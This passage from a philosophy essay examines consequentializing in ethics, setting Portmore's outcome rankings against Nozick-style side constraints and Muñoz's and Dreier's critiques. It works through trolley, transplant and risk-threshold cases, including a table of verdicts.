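In *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011), Dreier accepts much of the worry but draws a different conclusion. He thinks two theories that agree about every act in every possible situation differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. "The surgeon must not kill" and "the outcome in which the surgeon kills ranks lower" would then state the same view, and there would be no reason to prefer either wording. He also thinks our ordinary idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to separate from the idea of what we should choose.

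A case from Frank Jackson suggests that a complete ranking of outcomes doesn't settle every question about what someone ought to do, even if everyone accepts the ranking. In it, wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, nothing much if I raise neither, and something dreadful if I raise only my left. I could raise both, but I know that if I raise the left one, I won't raise the right. Philosophers who agree on how to rank these outcomes still disagree about whether I should raise my left arm. Some say I shouldn't, because dreadful things would follow. Others say I should, because it is part of the best thing I could do.

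### Whether the ranking explains anything

Consequentializing can look like a gimmick, a complaint the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Nozick. We decide that killing is wrong, call the outcome bad for that reason, and then say the killing is wrong because the outcome is bad. This is an objection to anyone who thinks the ranking of outcomes explains why the surgeon must not kill. It doesn't apply to Lazar, who wants the numbers only for calculation, or to Dreier, who thinks a moral theory and its consequentialized version are the same theory.

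Portmore does think so, and he tries to justify the ranking independently. He revises his judgments about acts and his judgments about which outcomes people should prefer until they fit together, treating neither as fixed. He argues that the surgeon should prefer not to kill because people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Many non-consequentialists already accept that people have this responsibility, so Portmore hasn't invented it to get the right verdict.

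Another objection is that a utility function still has the explanation backwards. Two earlier British philosophers, W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt, argued that if a broken promise is bad at all, it is bad because breaking it is wrong. In Christopher Howard's version, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard thinks the sixth stranger's value as a person is the reason you must not kill him. A consequentialist seems to replace that reason with your preference not to be a killer yourself.

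Portmore replies that a reason can come from the victim and still depend on what we should prefer. On his view, people have value as ends in themselves, so we owe them respect. We should therefore want not to treat them as mere means. An outcome in which we treat them that way ranks lower for us, and this makes the act wrong. He calls this view "Kantsequentialism". It answers the charge that the surgeon must care mostly about his own record. But the first two steps contain most of the explanation, and a Kantian who accepts them may see no need for the ranking.

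Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that assigning the badness to the act itself undermines the main reason for being a consequentialist, which is that many people find it hard to see how producing the best outcome could ever be wrong. Muñoz thinks this idea is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing an outcome. If some acts are also responses to a situation, such as keeping a promise or respecting a right, the promise or the right can be a reason against producing the best outcome. He compares this to belief, where few people feel compelled to say that believing 2 + 2 = 5 is justified if a despot offers you a fortune to believe it, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts.

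Killing one person to save five has the same narrow outcome as letting one person die to save five. Muñoz argues that if acting is only producing outcomes, nothing can make the killing worse. Including the killing in the broad outcome doesn't explain why it is worse, because the broad outcomes differ only if the acts already differ.

Muñoz uses an imagined case to argue that killing need not involve a physical difference, such as the movement of a surgeon's hand. A villain can make people disappear, or save them from disappearing, just by willing it. In one version, five people are about to disappear, and the villain saves them by making a sixth disappear. In another, all six are about to disappear, and he saves five. Nobody moves in either version, and the later effects are the same, but according to common sense he kills someone only in the first. Anyone who thinks this makes the first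 act worse accepts that more than production matters, and so loses the reason for thinking that the best outcome must always be permissible.

Muñoz's argument is a problem for someone who rejects side constraints on the grounds that only outcomes could matter, and then counts the killing as part of the outcome to protect the patient. It doesn't prevent a surgeon from using a consequentialized function.

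### Removing options before maximizing

Nozick's side constraints offer a way to protect the patient without giving the killing a number. The surgeon first crosses off every option that would be a forbidden killing. From the options that remain, he takes the one with the most expected survivors. If A is the set of options and F is the set of forbidden ones, he chooses

the a in A but not in F with the highest E(S | a).

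| Case | Crossed off | Survivors under what remains | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Nothing | Save the five: 5; save the one: 1 | Save the five |
| Switch, if turning is a forbidden killing | Turning the trolley | Let it run: 1 | Let it run |
| Switch, if it is not | Nothing | Turn it: 5; let it run: 1 | Turn it |
| Transplant | Operating | Refrain: 1 | Refrain |
| Prevention | Killing the one | Refuse: 1 | Refuse |

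There is no penalty *k* to outweigh, so the patient stays protected even when a serum made from the patient's body could save 1,000 people or a million. In Prevention, the villain's five murders don't have to be compared with the one murder that would stop them. Hans, Franz and Jens each rule out the murder he would commit, so their murders don't have to be ranked.

But the filter fails in some cases. Under it, as under the agent-relative penalty, the nurse should stay silent instead of calling security. The surgeon should even take the pill that would remove their scruples overnight, unless we also forbid helping to bring about a later killing. The filter also forbids both options open to Foot's driver, leaving him none. We could let him choose the option with the fewest deaths when everything is forbidden, but then we would be ranking killings again.

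The filter shares two of the hardest problems with penalties. It works only if we can define which killings are forbidden, and the second table row for Switch shows how much depends on that definition. A maximizer will also search the remaining options for one that falls just outside that definition.

The filter also needs a rule for risk, because excluding every option that might kill someone would rule out surgery. Portmore describes a more specific constraint, under which a chance *n* of murdering someone is allowed only if the act saves at least *n* × 1,000 lives. In his example, Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing a bystander. She may not spin it, because a 50% chance requires saving at least 500.

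Under this rule the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient to save five others, because a certain killing must save at least 1,000 lives. Removing organs from a donor with a 0.9% chance of being alive would have to save at least nine. Each donor saves three, so removing the organs is forbidden unless the chance is 0.3% or less. We would get exactly the same result by subtracting 1,000 lives for a killing, multiplied by its probability. So even with the filter we have to choose a penalty, which is now part of the definition of a forbidden act.

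### Portmore's case for a ranking

Portmore thinks we should therefore use a ranking from the start. He argues that supporters of side constraints already accept most of this approach. They agree that we should have ends such as saving lives and keeping promises, and that we should usually do what best achieves them. Otherwise they couldn't explain why someone who rightly breaks a promise to save a life should still regret breaking it. Portmore argues that if we give each end the right weight, we get the same verdicts as a carefully specified constraint, so we don't need the constraint.

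Replacing the constraint with weights makes the theory simpler in one respect, because it then has only one kind of part. But the weights may be just as complicated as the constraint. We still have to decide how much more the surgeon should care about not killing his patient than about saving five, 50 or 5,000 others.

Portmore also thinks a ranking fits the nature of action. Whenever we act intentionally, he argues, we aim to make the world go a certain way, even if we aim only to perform the act. So it is natural to think we should do whatever makes the world go as we ought to want. Muñoz rejects this picture for anyone who distinguishes killing from letting die, so the fit favors a ranking only if Portmore can answer him.

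His third argument concerns cases where there is no fact about whether an act breaks a constraint. Lupe had been drinking at a party when she said she promised to vote for a certain candidate, and there may be no fact about whether she was sober enough to make a promise. If the rule is "don't break promises", then there is no fact about whether she may vote for someone else. A ranking can still give an answer. Lupe should want it to be definitely true that she has broken no promise, and she can weigh this against the benefit of electing a better candidate.

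The same difficulty could arise for organ donors. If dying is gradual, there may be a few minutes when it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that removing someone's heart would kill them. A surgeon with a filter must either forbid the operation or allow it. If he forbids all the doubtful cases, patients who need those organs would die. If he forbids only the definite killings, he has no reason to wait when a case is doubtful. With a ranking, he can treat the doubt as a serious reason against operating and weigh it against the lives at stake.

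In return, Portmore gives up Kant's claim that each person has a worth nothing else can outweigh. He finds it implausible anyway, because it would rule out killing in self-defense. Under his ranking, the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient to save five others, but murdering one person could be right if it were the only way to prevent hundreds of murders.
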